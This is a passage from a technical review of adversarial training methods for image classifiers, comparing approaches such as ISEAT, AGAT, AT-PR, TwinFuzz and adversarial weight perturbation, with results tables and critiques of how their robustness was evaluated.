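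Their full method, Instance-adaptive Smoothness Enhanced Adversarial Training (ISEAT), ranks the examples in each batch by vulnerability. In a batch of four, if the attack raises the losses by 1.5, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1, the examples get weights w of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Ranks keep the overall strength of the penalty steady even if vulnerability falls across the whole batch. The loss for each example is

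L(θ + v, x + δ, y) + λ · w · ‖f(x + δ; θ + v) − f(x; θ)‖²

where f gives the logits and v is a small worst-case change to the model's weights, which serves to smooth the weight loss landscape. The penalty resembles the ALR penalty that Dai and colleagues use, except that it squares the distance between the logits, perturbs the weights as well as the input, and presses harder on weak examples.

ISEAT raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 from 53.42% to 56.54% and left clean accuracy about the same, at 86.02%. On SVHN, with the smaller PreActResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 47.48% to 54.04%. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 25.12% to 28.17%, but clean accuracy fell by about three points.

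The method also greatly reduced robust overfitting. On Tiny ImageNet, standard training lost 5.90 points of AutoAttack accuracy between its best checkpoint and the end of training, and ISEAT lost 0.39. (The search for the best checkpoint used PGD accuracy on the test images, so the best-checkpoint figures for both methods are probably a little optimistic.)

Little of this comes from finding the weak examples. Li and Spratling fine-tuned the same CIFAR-10 network with different weighting schemes:

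| Penalty | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard PGD training) | 85.90% | 53.42% |
| Same weight for every example | 85.15% | 56.20% |
| Only the weakest 10% | 85.53% | 56.36% |
| Weight by rank | 85.63% | 56.46% |

Smoothing every example equally gave 2.78 of the 3.04 points gained in robust accuracy. Weighting by rank added the other 0.26 points and about half a point of clean accuracy, both comparable to the variation between runs. The whole method took about 18% more time per batch than standard PGD training.

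Li and Spratling call attacking strong examples harder fundamentally defective, partly because ISEAT beat one earlier method of that kind by about nine points. Fakorede and colleagues' results are evidence against such a general conclusion. When they combined their budgets with weight smoothing, AutoAttack accuracy reached 56.02% on the same data set and network design, only half a point below ISEAT. The two approaches also don't strictly contradict each other, since one changes the attack and the other adds a penalty. But if opposite treatments of the same weak examples both help by similar amounts, the scores are probably not the main source of the gains.

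### Perturbing fewer examples

Vulnerability scores can also save computation. If strong examples contribute little to robustness, the training program might skip the inner attack for them. In *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* (VDAT), Feng, Fan and Sun (2025) do this with a margin-based score and a filter that reduces the amount of data in adversarial training. They compare VDAT with fast adversarial training methods, which already use attacks that need less computation than PGD. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the full-size ImageNet-1K, they report higher clean and adversarial accuracy, with up to 76% better efficiency than the best fast methods. They found similar benefits when searching automatically for robust network designs.

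However, a margin is a questionable guide to which examples to skip. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large score margin at a point and still change arbitrarily steeply nearby. The proof uses a two-class model in which one logit is A − nt, where t is the distance moved in some direction, and the other is always zero. The margin at the starting point is A and the steepness is n, and the two can be chosen independently. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the loss at the starting point is about 0.00005, but the decision boundary is 0.01 away.

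Their method, AGAT, estimates the steepness. It alters each training image in a way that should preserve its label, such as flipping it, shifting it or erasing a patch, and computes

s = ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖₂ / (‖x − x̃‖₂ + η)

where x̃ is the altered image and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the logits move by 1.5 and the image by 3, the score is about 0.5, which would have put the image among the most unstable 5% or so of CIFAR-10 training images at epoch 12. AGAT runs ten-step PGD on the 20% or 30% of each batch with the highest scores and trains on clean versions of the rest.

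The score has the opposite limitation from the margin, since it measures only steepness. In the same two-class model, an example with A = 1,000 and n = 1,000 is just as steep as before, but the boundary is a full unit away. Estimating the distance, which is A/n in this model, requires both numbers.

The altered images are also far outside the ball available to the attacker. Asante and colleagues prove that their score never exceeds the model's worst steepness within a neighbourhood, provided the altered image stays inside that neighbourhood. If erasing an 8 × 8 patch of a colour image changes each of the patch's values by 0.3, the image moves by about 4.2 in the L2 norm, whereas an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows only 1.74. A high score therefore shows that the model is unstable somewhere in a large region, but not necessarily within the attacker's small ball.

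These are the results with a PreActResNet-18, with robust accuracy under 50-step PGD:

| Images perturbed | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 robust | Tiny ImageNet robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.87% | 36.09% | 14.21% | 8.81% |
| Random 20% | 71.44% | 31.95% | 10.22% | 8.79% |
| 20% by margin | 73.56% | 31.92% | 12.83% | 5.85% |
| 20% by AGAT | 74.40% | 38.49% | 18.27% | 12.90% |

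Choosing examples by margin was no better than choosing them at random on CIFAR-10 and was worse on Tiny ImageNet. AGAT beat both methods, and even beat PGD training applied to every image.

That last result needs caution because its baseline is very weak. Li and Spratling got 51.78% from standard PGD training with the same network design, data set and type of attack, compared with 36.09% here. Asante and colleagues' network reached only 83.46% clean accuracy even without adversarial training, so all of their networks were probably undertrained, and AGAT may simply help a network learn faster early on. On MNIST, where the baseline was strong, AGAT with 20% of the images reached 93.52%, slightly below the 93.86% from full PGD training. Gradient masking also remains possible because none of the tests used AutoAttack.

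When AGAT ran PGD on 20% of the training images, it cut training time from 230 to 114 minutes on Tiny ImageNet but only from 18.7 to 16.1 minutes on CIFAR-10. The reported saving on CIFAR-100, from 36.6 to 16.0 minutes, is hard to interpret because full PGD training should take about as long there as on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of training images of the same size.

### When another attack finds different weak examples

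All of these methods assume that an example has a definite level of vulnerability, but Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* that this level depends on the attack.

Gao and colleagues' main target was an earlier method called geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT). It counts how many PGD steps the attacker needs to fool the model on each example and gives more weight in the loss to examples that need fewer steps. The weights drop steeply as the count rises. With one setting and a ten-step attack, the weight before rescaling is 0.98 for an example that needs 3 steps, 0.5 for one that needs 5, and 0.02 for one that needs 7. Gao and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2.

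Gao and colleagues compared PGD, which raises the ordinary classification loss, with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which tries to raise a wrong class's score above the correct one. Both attacks searched the same L∞ ball of radius 8/255. The 20% of training images most vulnerable to PGD differed substantially from the 20% most vulnerable to C&W. A method that concentrates on one group therefore neglects many examples in the other.

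The damage shows up in test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 82.88% | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
| GAIRAT | 80.97% | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% |
| Local reweighting | 82.80% | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% |

GAIRAT gained five points under PGD but lost sixteen under AutoAttack with the same norm and budget, so it isn't even agnostic to the attack algorithm by the tests described earlier. Fakorede and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network. GAIRAT and another method that weights losses by margin exceeded 60% under PGD but fell to 42.29% and 47.11% under AutoAttack, where standard PGD training reached 51.92%.

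Disagreement between attacks may be only part of the explanation, because Gao and colleagues used a different formula for each attack: the probability of the correct class for PGD, and the score margin for C&W. Suppose that after an attack, one image has a probability of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.38 for the closest wrong one, and another image has 0.35 and 0.10. The PGD formula ranks the second image as weaker and the C&W formula ranks the first as weaker, even though both are applied to the same perturbed images. GAIRAT also did badly against C&W when it was trained on C&W examples. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a weighting rule that suits only PGD, but gradient masking would also produce high accuracy under PGD and low accuracy under stronger attacks.

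Their remedy, local reweighting, trains on both PGD and C&W versions of each image and weights each version separately. It also sets a minimum total weight for each image so that none drops out of training. The evidence for this remedy is weaker than the evidence for the objection. Accuracy improved under the two attacks used in training, but AutoAttack accuracy rose by only 0.03 points, well within the variation between runs. The minimum weight does seem useful, since AutoAttack accuracy was 47.80% without it and 48.90% in a version that applied it to PGD examples.

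The objection applies most strongly to ISEAT's score among the newer ones, since that score is the loss increase under PGD (with perturbed weights). Yet ISEAT keeps its gains under AutoAttack, probably because its ranking affects only the extra penalty. Every image keeps its full adversarial loss, and even the strongest image in a batch gets some of the penalty, so a mistaken ranking does little harm.

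Fakorede and colleagues compute their score margin from the clean image, so it doesn't depend directly on an attack, though the model's probabilities still reflect its earlier PGD training. Their method also perturbs every image. With the WideResNet, its gain was 3.06 points under PGD and 2.24 under AutoAttack, so it held up fairly well when the attack changed.

AGAT's score uses no attack either, but its selection rule is much stricter. At least 70% of the images in each batch get no adversarial perturbation, so there is no safeguard when the score misses a weak image. Scores change during training, so an image left out in one epoch may be selected in the next. A test with C&W or AutoAttack would be needed to show whether that is enough. VDAT's filter carries a similar risk. A margin computed from clean scores would at least avoid tying the filter to one attack, but an image that the filter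 wrongly removes would still get no adversarial training until the filter selects it again.

### Class confusions that recur across attacks

Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025) note in *Fairness is essential for robustness* that adversarially trained models are much more robust on some classes than on others, and that the weakest class lowers the whole model's robustness.

Looking at classes may avoid the disagreement between attacks about individual examples. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *M3C* that an adversarially trained classifier confuses the correct class with similar-looking ones in much the same pattern under diverse attacks, which they call consistent class confusion. Attacks can share this pattern even when they fool the model on different examples. Out of 100 cat pictures, PGD might fool the model on numbers 1 to 30 and another attack on numbers 21 to 50. Only ten pictures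 are on both lists, but the model could label most of the pictures on each list "dog".

If the pattern is stable, a trainer can use one attack to find the confused pairs of classes and expect some benefit against others. M3C adds a loss that separates the most confused classes, with weights that depend on the model's uncertainty. It also uses gradients to suppress features that contribute to the confusion and to strengthen the model's confidence in the correct class. Fu and colleagues report significantly better robustness to attacks not used in training, across several benchmarks and network designs. Whether the method is attack-agnostic depends on how widely the pattern holds across types of attack. PGD and C&W might well expose the same confused pairs, but artificial snow could hide different features of an object and cause different mistakes.

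### Correcting particular boundaries between classes

A class's robust accuracy measures how often the model misclassifies its images under attack, but not which classes the model mistakes them for. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses the direction of these errors to decide which class boundaries to correct. The method is for long-tailed data, where a few classes have most of the images. In the paper's version of CIFAR-10, the largest class has 50 times as many training images as the smallest, and attacks often push images from rare classes into common ones.

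Every ten epochs, the training program attacks a subset of the training images and records how many from each class i the model assigns to each other class j. It then scores each pair:

Gᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ · hⱼ · Aᵢⱼ

P is the share of attacked images from class i that the model labels as j. The factor h is the square root of class j's size relative to the largest class, so errors towards common classes count for more. A is one divided by the distance between the two classes' average features under attack, so errors between classes that the network represents similarly also count for more.

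Suppose the attack makes the model classify 30% of trucks as aeroplanes and 20% as ships. The data contain 5,000 aeroplanes, the largest class, and 1,250 ships, and both classes are at a distance of 0.5 from trucks. The truck–aeroplane score is 0.3 × 1 × 2 = 0.6, and the truck–ship score is 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2. Training therefore puts three times as much emphasis on correcting the truck–aeroplane boundary as on correcting the truck–ship boundary, although the truck–aeroplane error is only 1.5 times as common.

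For each class, the program keeps the three highest-scoring targets, rescales their scores and averages them with earlier ones to reduce noise. It then adds a penalty whenever the correct class's logit on an attacked image doesn't exceed a target's logit by at least a set amount, m. If m is 1 and an attacked image of a truck has logits of 2.0 for truck and 1.6 for aeroplane, the shortfall is 0.6. The program multiplies this by the score for the truck-aeroplane pair and by a weight for the truck class.

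The robust errors also determine each class's weight and the strength of its TRADES penalty. Zhao and colleagues describe two signals as complementary: how far a class's robust accuracy is below the average, and how often its attacked images are misclassified. Both are calculated from the same robust accuracy, though, so the second adds no new information. Only the pair scores take into account which wrong class the images are assigned to.

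The method can be added to PGD training, TRADES or training with weight smoothing. These are AutoAttack results on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. "Rarer classes" means the 80% of classes with the fewest training images. RoBal is an earlier method that corrects for class frequency.

| Training | All classes | Rarer classes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.90% | 15.48% |
| RoBal | 32.29% | 24.53% |
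| PGD with confusion-geometry rebalancing | 33.01% | 25.09% |
| Weight smoothing | 29.15% | 14.78% |
| Weight smoothing with confusion-geometry rebalancing | 37.37% | 30.55% |

The improvement over plain PGD is large, but the one over RoBal is less than a percentage point unless the method also uses weight smoothing. Small differences are weak evidence here because, in the main WideResNet comparison, plain PGD training has 26.86% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 28.90% under AutoAttack, which should be the harder test. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, adding the method to PGD training raised AutoAttack accuracy on the rarer classes from 15.53% to 17.03% but slightly lowered overall accuracy, to 17.25%.

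Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using TRADES and a ResNet on long-tailed CIFAR-10. Without the penalty on confused pairs, 20-step PGD accuracy on the rarer classes fell from 27.06% to 24.61%, while accuracy over all classes rose from 34.92% to 35.41%. The penalty therefore shifts some robustness from common classes to rare ones. Removing the adjustment for class frequency had a much larger effect, cutting accuracy on the rarer classes to 20.49% and overall clean accuracy from 68.29% to 56.10%.

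The method still depends on PGD, both for the training perturbations and for finding the confused pairs. It also gives rare classes larger perturbation budgets, a technique from earlier work on long-tailed data. Its gains persist when the attack algorithm is changed to C&W or AutoAttack, but all the tests used L∞ perturbations. It is also unclear how much the method would help on ordinary CIFAR-10. Because the classes there are equally common, the frequency adjustment has no effect and h is 1 for every class, so any gain would have to come from the class weights and the penalty on confused pairs.

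## Finding and correcting weak regions around an input

After selecting an image for training, we still have to choose where around it to search for errors. PGD returns one perturbation per image, the one with the highest loss it found, and training corrects the model at that point. The model may make other errors in the same perturbation ball, and PGD doesn't measure how much of the ball they fill.

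### The tallest peak and the widest one

In a one-dimensional example, an attacker can change an image by any amount from −1 to 1. The model misclassifies the image for changes between 0.50 and 0.52, where the loss rises to 5, and between −0.9 and −0.5, where it reaches 2. A successful attack returns a point in the narrow interval because the loss is higher there. That interval covers 1% of the range, while the wide one covers 20%.

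If training removes the narrow interval, the worst-case loss falls from 5 to 2, but the model still misclassifies 20% of the range. If training removes the wide interval instead, the model misclassifies only 1% of the range, but the worst-case loss stays at 5. Robust accuracy doesn't change in either case, because an image counts as a failure if even one error remains.

Probabilistic robustness is instead the probability that the model labels an input correctly after a random perturbation of limited size, usually drawn uniformly from the ball. In the example, it rises from 79% to 99% if the wide interval disappears. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that this measure is more practical when nobody is attacking the system, because engineers then only need to keep the risk of failure below some threshold. It is the wrong measure against a deliberate attacker,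 who will look for the remaining 1% of perturbations that cause errors.

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed a training goal between average-case and worst-case performance. As *It Begins with a Boundary* (2026) describes it, the model must be right on all but a chosen share p of the perturbations. With p at 5%, the image above counts as robust once the wide interval is gone. *It Begins with a Boundary* also identifies geometric pathologies in the original formulation and proposes a repair. A related version minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst tail of the random perturbations. Both versions sample perturbations at random and use no input attack, so they are attack-agnostic in the strict sense.

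### Training on the widest error region

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, keep the min-max form of adversarial training but change what the inner search looks for. Their method, AT-PR, has this objective:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of k ], where every point within distance k of x + δ is an error

The inner search therefore looks for the adversarial example with the most room around it, even if another one has a higher loss. No formula solves this for a deep network, so the training program approximates it for each image:

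1. It runs PGD ten times from random starting points, within the usual 8/255. Each run also gets a random step size and between 7 and 12 steps, which makes it likelier that the runs end in different error regions.
2. From each adversarial example it follows the gradient back towards the nearest decision boundary, for at most 20 iterations. The distance covered is an estimate of the region's size.
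3. It keeps the example with the largest distance and trains on it.

If three runs found errors at distances of 0.004, 0.011 and 0.007 from the boundary, the program would train on the one at 0.011. The weight update lowers the loss at that point but doesn't shrink k directly. As Zhao explains it, the hope is that the loss on neighbouring errors falls too.

The argument that the search converges has two parts. The first is that enough PGD runs will find every error region. If a random start leads to a particular region with probability P, then N runs miss it with probability (1 − P)ᴺ. Ten runs will almost certainly find a region that attracts 60% of starting points. They have about a two-in-three chance of finding one that attracts 10%, and only about a one-in-ten chance of finding one that attracts 1%. The guarantee holds as N grows without limit, and it assumes a smooth loss and PGD runs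 long enough to settle.

The boundary search requires that the model not change too steeply and that its gradients not vanish near the boundary. Gradient masking can make them vanish. Even when both conditions hold, the search may end at a boundary point that isn't the nearest one and so overestimate the region's size.

Using k to find the largest share of errors has a more basic problem. In two dimensions, a region that contains a big ball usually has a big area. But in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, an L∞ ball with half the allowed radius fills only (1/2)³⁰⁷² of the allowed ball, or about one part in 10⁹²⁵. An error region can therefore contain a very wide ball and still be so small in volume that random sampling would practically never find it.

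The two searches may also often find the same points. For a two-class linear model, the adversarial example with the highest loss is the one farthest past the decision boundary, which also has the most room around it. To the extent that a network behaves linearly within the ball, AT-PR would train on much the same points as PGD but take longer to find them.

### What the method gains

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained 38 models and report that AT-PR improved probabilistic robustness more than ordinary adversarial training did, with a smaller loss of generalisation. Later the same year, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 222 models on seven data sets in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*. Five of AT-PR's developers also worked on this benchmark, so it is unlikely to be biased against the method.

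These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The two noise columns give probabilistic robustness under uniform noise of up to 0.03 (roughly the training budget of 8/255) and up to 0.12, counting only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
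| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 25 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |

AT-PR has the best probabilistic robustness in the table, but its lead over PGD training is 0.05 points at the smaller radius and 0.61 at the larger. Its clean accuracy is 2.5 points higher and its AutoAttack accuracy 2.3 points lower, and it takes more than five times as long. (This version used five PGD candidates, not ten.)

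Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried KL-PGD, a much faster method that makes nearly the same trade-off. It generates perturbations the way TRADES does and then trains on them much as PGD training does. It reached 87.55% clean accuracy, 44.77% under AutoAttack and 94.72% under the larger noise, and took 27 seconds per epoch. The claim about generalisation also doesn't hold here, because the gap between training and test accuracy under 20-step PGD was larger for AT-PR (27.43 points) than for PGD training (25.02 points).

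The benchmark's main conclusion is that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with ordinary adversarial training, so there may be little practical need for methods that target it. The linear model may explain this. With 3,072 equal weights, uniform noise typically shifts the score by only about 1% as much as a worst-case perturbation of the same size. If an attacker needs a tenth of the budget to cross the boundary, random noise at the full budget will almost never cross it. The ordinary network in the table is in roughly this position, since it has no robustness to attack but still gets 97.64% under the smaller noise. Adversarial training moves the boundary much further from the input than is needed to withstand random noise.

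The measure leaves out every image the network already gets wrong, so "free" is too generous. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives a rough figure for all images. At the smaller radius, that figure is 93.3% for the network trained on noise, 86.1% for AT-PR and 83.5% for PGD training. Training on random noise is therefore the better choice for someone who only cares about random noise of that size, and it also takes a tenth of the time. At 0.12, the figures are 82.4% for AT-PR, 79.5% for PGD and 66.4% for noise training.

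The CVaR row shows that a network trained without any attack can still appear robust under one attack and fail under others. That network had 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0.0% under both C&W and AutoAttack.

### A second test, and a newer rival

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) retrained AT-PR as a baseline in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, AT-PR reached 40.58% accuracy under PGD and 80.33% clean accuracy, compared with 45.80% and 82.00% for PGD training. The benchmark had found higher clean accuracy for AT-PR, so that advantage seems to depend on the training set-up.

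On CIFAR-100, with the same network design, TRADES beat AT-PR on clean accuracy, under PGD and, at all but the smallest scale of random perturbation, on the measure AT-PR was built for:

| Training | Clean | PGD | Random perturbations at scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.50% | 22.48% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | 53.56% | 26.74% | 56.24% |
| AT-PR | 52.67% | 21.48% | 47.64% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 53.54% | 17.50% | 59.78% |

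The new method in the last row, PAT, samples perturbations instead of searching for a peak in the loss. It starts from a random image and repeatedly adds a little noise, then takes a gradient step that favours a high loss and closeness to the original picture. The resulting perturbations spread over the regions where the model errs. PAT then weights each one in proportion to exp(−β · loss), so the most extreme examples count for less. Most adversarial training tries to do the opposite, and PAT does worse in the PGD column as a result.

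Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir describe AT-PR's boundary search as heuristic and contrast it with their own method, which they derive from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. But the version they train departs from the derivation. It draws one perturbation per image, where the theory calls for many, and it uses a very small β (they suggest 0.001). With that value, an example with a loss of 5 gets 99.6% of the weight of an example with a loss of 1.

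Most of PAT's advantage probably comes from the sampling, and the ablations are consistent with this. Removing the weights lowered robustness to random perturbations by 3.14 points for a large network on CIFAR-100 but raised it by 0.05 points for the ResNet-18. Adding the weights to PGD training helped in some cases and hurt in others.

Neither AT-PR nor PAT is agnostic about the type of perturbation. AT-PR draws all its candidates from PGD in a single L∞ ball, and PAT measures closeness with the L2 norm. The tests at larger radii show some robustness beyond the training radius, but only to random noise, which is much weaker than an attack.

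### Points that become weak again

A correction in one part of the ball can create an error in another. In *Focus on Hiders*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied "hiders", perturbed images that a network classifies correctly in one epoch and gets wrong in a later one. Hiders appeared throughout training, with both PGD training and TRADES, and there were more of them when the two epochs were further apart. They also collected 1,000 adversarial examples that fooled a network at epoch 150 and tested them on saved copies from epochs 100 to 149. Some of the earlier copies correctly classified examples that the later network got wrong. The errors also came and went, so a single episode of forgetting doesn't explain them.

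The worst point PGD finds today may therefore be one that the network could handle yesterday. Li, Hu and colleagues add a second term to the training objective: the highest loss that any currently safe point will have under a future version of the network. They argue in a theorem that it is enough to look one epoch ahead, but even that version doesn't exist yet, so their method builds a stand-in for it:

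1. Pick a point somewhere between the clean image and its adversarial version. A Gaussian distribution, fitted to where hiders appeared relative to those two images, determines how far along.
2. Copy the network and move the copy's weights one step in the direction that raises the loss at that point. The copy now has a weakness that the real network might develop.
3. Run an inner attack against the copy and compute the weight gradient that would correct it.
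4. Update the real network with a weighted sum of this gradient and its own adversarial training gradient.

The weights depend on how much each network's output changes under attack. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between clean and attacked outputs is 0.2 for the real network and 0.5 for the copy, the copy's gradient gets a weight of e^0.5 / (e^0.2 + e^0.5), or about 57%.

Li, Hu and colleagues report that the method improves both clean and robust accuracy, but hiders may not be the reason. The method moves the weights to raise the loss and then takes the training gradient there. This is very close to the weight perturbation that ISEAT uses for smoothing, which improves robustness without referring to earlier epochs. A useful control would be to move the copy's weights to raise the loss at an ordinary adversarial example or at a random point in the ball. If that worked equally well, the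 theory about hiders would not be needed to explain the improvement.

The second inner attack also roughly doubles the computation in each training step. Looking one epoch ahead doesn't make the method less dependent on the threat model, because its adversarial examples still come from the same kind of attack within the same ball.

### TwinFuzz: a search with two models

Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program many altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. *TWINFUZZ* (Dai, Mo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applies this technique to classifiers. Its stated aim is robustness to attacks that weren't used in training, so it is one of the more direct attempts at an attack-agnostic method.

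The method uses a "vulnerable" model with no adversarial training and a "resistant" model with some. For most data sets, that training applied PGD and FGSM perturbations to 20% of the training data. Standard attacks supply the first batch of adversarial examples, and the search then has three stages.

The first stage, agreement mining, keeps an adversarial example only if both models give it the same label. The reasoning is that the example has probably fooled the vulnerable model, so if the resistant model agrees, it has probably been fooled too, or nearly. This stage doesn't need correct labels. But the models also agree when the attack has failed and both are right. Dai, Mo and colleagues also suppose that a shared mistake shows the example lies near the decision boundary, but both models could be confidently wrong.

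A filter then discards examples that look too different from the original picture, as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and matches human judgement better than a pixel-by-pixel difference does.

The remaining examples become seeds for mutation. The program changes each one by following the gradient of a score, with a random step size and a limit on the number of changes per seed:

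λ · ε‖∇ₓ f(x)‖₂ + β · H(ŷ) + CE(f(x), y)

The first term is large where the model is sensitive to small changes in the input. H is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when the model gives every class the same probability, and CE is the classification loss. The last two terms come from the information bottleneck, a theory that a network generalises badly if its internal representation keeps too much detail about the input. Searching for inputs that raise these terms should therefore find ones where the model generalises badly.

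However, the score can be higher for confident errors than for inputs on the decision boundary. In a two-class model, with β set to 1 and the sensitivity term ignored, an input with a probability of 0.9 for the correct class scores 0.43, and one on the boundary scores 1.39. An input with a probability of only 0.1 for the correct class scores 2.63, because its loss is so high. Entropy has a maximum and the loss doesn't, so raising β changes how far the search goes but not its direction. If it runs long enough, the search moves past the boundary and into confident errors, much as an ordinary attack does. Only the mutation limit, the filter and the sensitivity term might prevent this.

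When fuzzing ends, TwinFuzz fine-tunes the resistant model on all the examples it has collected. Ordinary adversarial training computes new perturbations against the current weights at every step, but TwinFuzz's examples reflect the model's weaknesses before fine-tuning. Some of these examples may no longer matter after the first few updates, and fine-tuning can create new weak regions that TwinFuzz doesn't look for until the next round of fuzzing.

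Dai, Mo and colleagues tested TwinFuzz on six data sets and nine network designs. They report larger gains than earlier testing tools achieved, both against the kinds of attack used in training and against other kinds. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used weak networks. Before any adversarial training or fuzzing, the three networks had accuracies of 75.99%, 76.98% and 77.86% on unaltered images, whereas an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95%. Even the most robust model on RobustBench makes far fewer errors on such images than these networks did. Improvements to these networks are poor evidence of how much the method would improve a well-trained network.

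### Whether testing leads to repair

*Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) gives more general reasons for caution about this line of work. It examined 30 papers from leading software-engineering venues and found that only nine used their results to improve a model. None of the nine measured whether the improvement carried over to data from a different distribution. Most of the other 21 generated new test inputs and judged them by how much of the network they exercised.

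Finding more errors is a poor goal when testing a classifier. In ordinary software, each bug may need its own fix. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that an adversarial example usually has a great many others near it that come from the same defect, so a tool can report thousands of failures from one weak region. They argue that evaluations should show that a testing method improves the model, as measured on an independent test set. They list ten ways an evaluation can go wrong, and each of the 30 papers had inadequately addressed at least three. Their experiments on six popular testing libraries showed that these problems can change a paper's conclusions.

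TwinFuzz addresses part of this. It retrains the models, reports the effect on clean accuracy and measures robustness under attack, which is more than most of the papers in that survey do. But its main comparison is with other testing tools, and outperforming them doesn't show much if they barely improve robustness. The more important comparison is with plain PGD training on every image, using the same starting network and the same total computing time. TwinFuzz's resistant models start from a much lighter version of adversarial training, so some of the gain could come from additional adversarial training alone.

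The comparison of TwinFuzz with earlier tools uses three attacks. DeepFool looks for a nearby decision boundary, and the other two, which are similar to PGD, are the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, and a version with momentum. All three follow the model's gradients, so gradient masking could inflate the scores on all of them. The last two also resemble the attacks used to train the resistant models, which makes them a weak test of robustness to unfamiliar attacks. The CVaR network's accuracy fell from 33.45% under PGD to zero under AutoAttack, which shows how much a gradient attack can overstate robustness. Good results on these three attacks don't rule out the same problem in a model that TwinFuzz has repaired.

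## Finding and correcting sensitive weights and steep loss

AT-PR and TwinFuzz look for particular altered images that a network gets wrong. Other methods look for changes to the weights or the input that make the loss rise steeply, and train the network so that the loss rises more slowly.

Suppose the loss near a network's current weights is 0.5 + 20a² + 0.2b², where a and b are changes to two of the weights. Changing the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.2, while the same change to the second raises it by only 0.002. The model is therefore vulnerable to changes in the first weight. Ordinary training doesn't account for this, because the loss at the current weights is 0.5 however steeply it rises around them. To correct the vulnerability, the training program can move the weights slightly in the steep direction, compute the gradient there, and apply it to the original weights. Repeating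 this update tends to lead to weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

An attacker who alters images can't touch the weights, so it isn't obvious why this should help.

### Adversarial Weight Perturbation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* combined this idea with ordinary adversarial training. The method, AWP, perturbs both the images and the weights:

min over θ of max over v of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

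Each image has its own perturbation δ, but all images share one weight perturbation v. The size limit on v applies to each layer l separately: ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖. With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have norm 20 can change by at most 0.1 in norm.

The limit is relative to the size of a layer's weights because layers can be rescaled without changing the network's outputs. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same. Relative to the weights, a fixed limit would then be ten times tighter for the first layer and ten times looser for the second.

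For each batch, the default algorithm works as follows:

1. Set v to zero and move each image to a random point in its ball.
2. Run ten PGD steps on the images against the network with weights θ + v. Since v is still zero, this is the usual inner attack.
3. Compute the average loss on the perturbed images and its gradient with respect to the weights. In each layer, rescale this gradient to a length of γ‖θ_l‖ and add it to v.
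4. If v is over the limit in any layer, shrink it to the limit. (After a single step it is exactly at the limit, so this matters only for versions with more steps.)
5. Compute the training gradient at θ + v on the same perturbed images, take an ordinary step, and subtract v again.

The last step amounts to θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + v, x′, y), so the weight perturbation v affects the update but doesn't stay in the network. Using more steps to compute v brought almost no improvement. The default version adds about 8% to training time.

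These are results on CIFAR-10 with large WideResNets. RST is a version of TRADES that also uses unlabelled images.

| Training | Clean | Clean with AWP | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| RST | 89.69% | 88.25% | 59.53% | 60.05% |

AWP also prevents most robust overfitting. Under 20-step PGD, the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained PreActResNet-18 peaked at 52.79% and fell to 44.44% by the end of training. With AWP, it peaked at 55.39% and ended at 54.73%. AWP's gain was therefore about ten points at the end of training but 2.6 points when each network is measured at its peak, where AWP's clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

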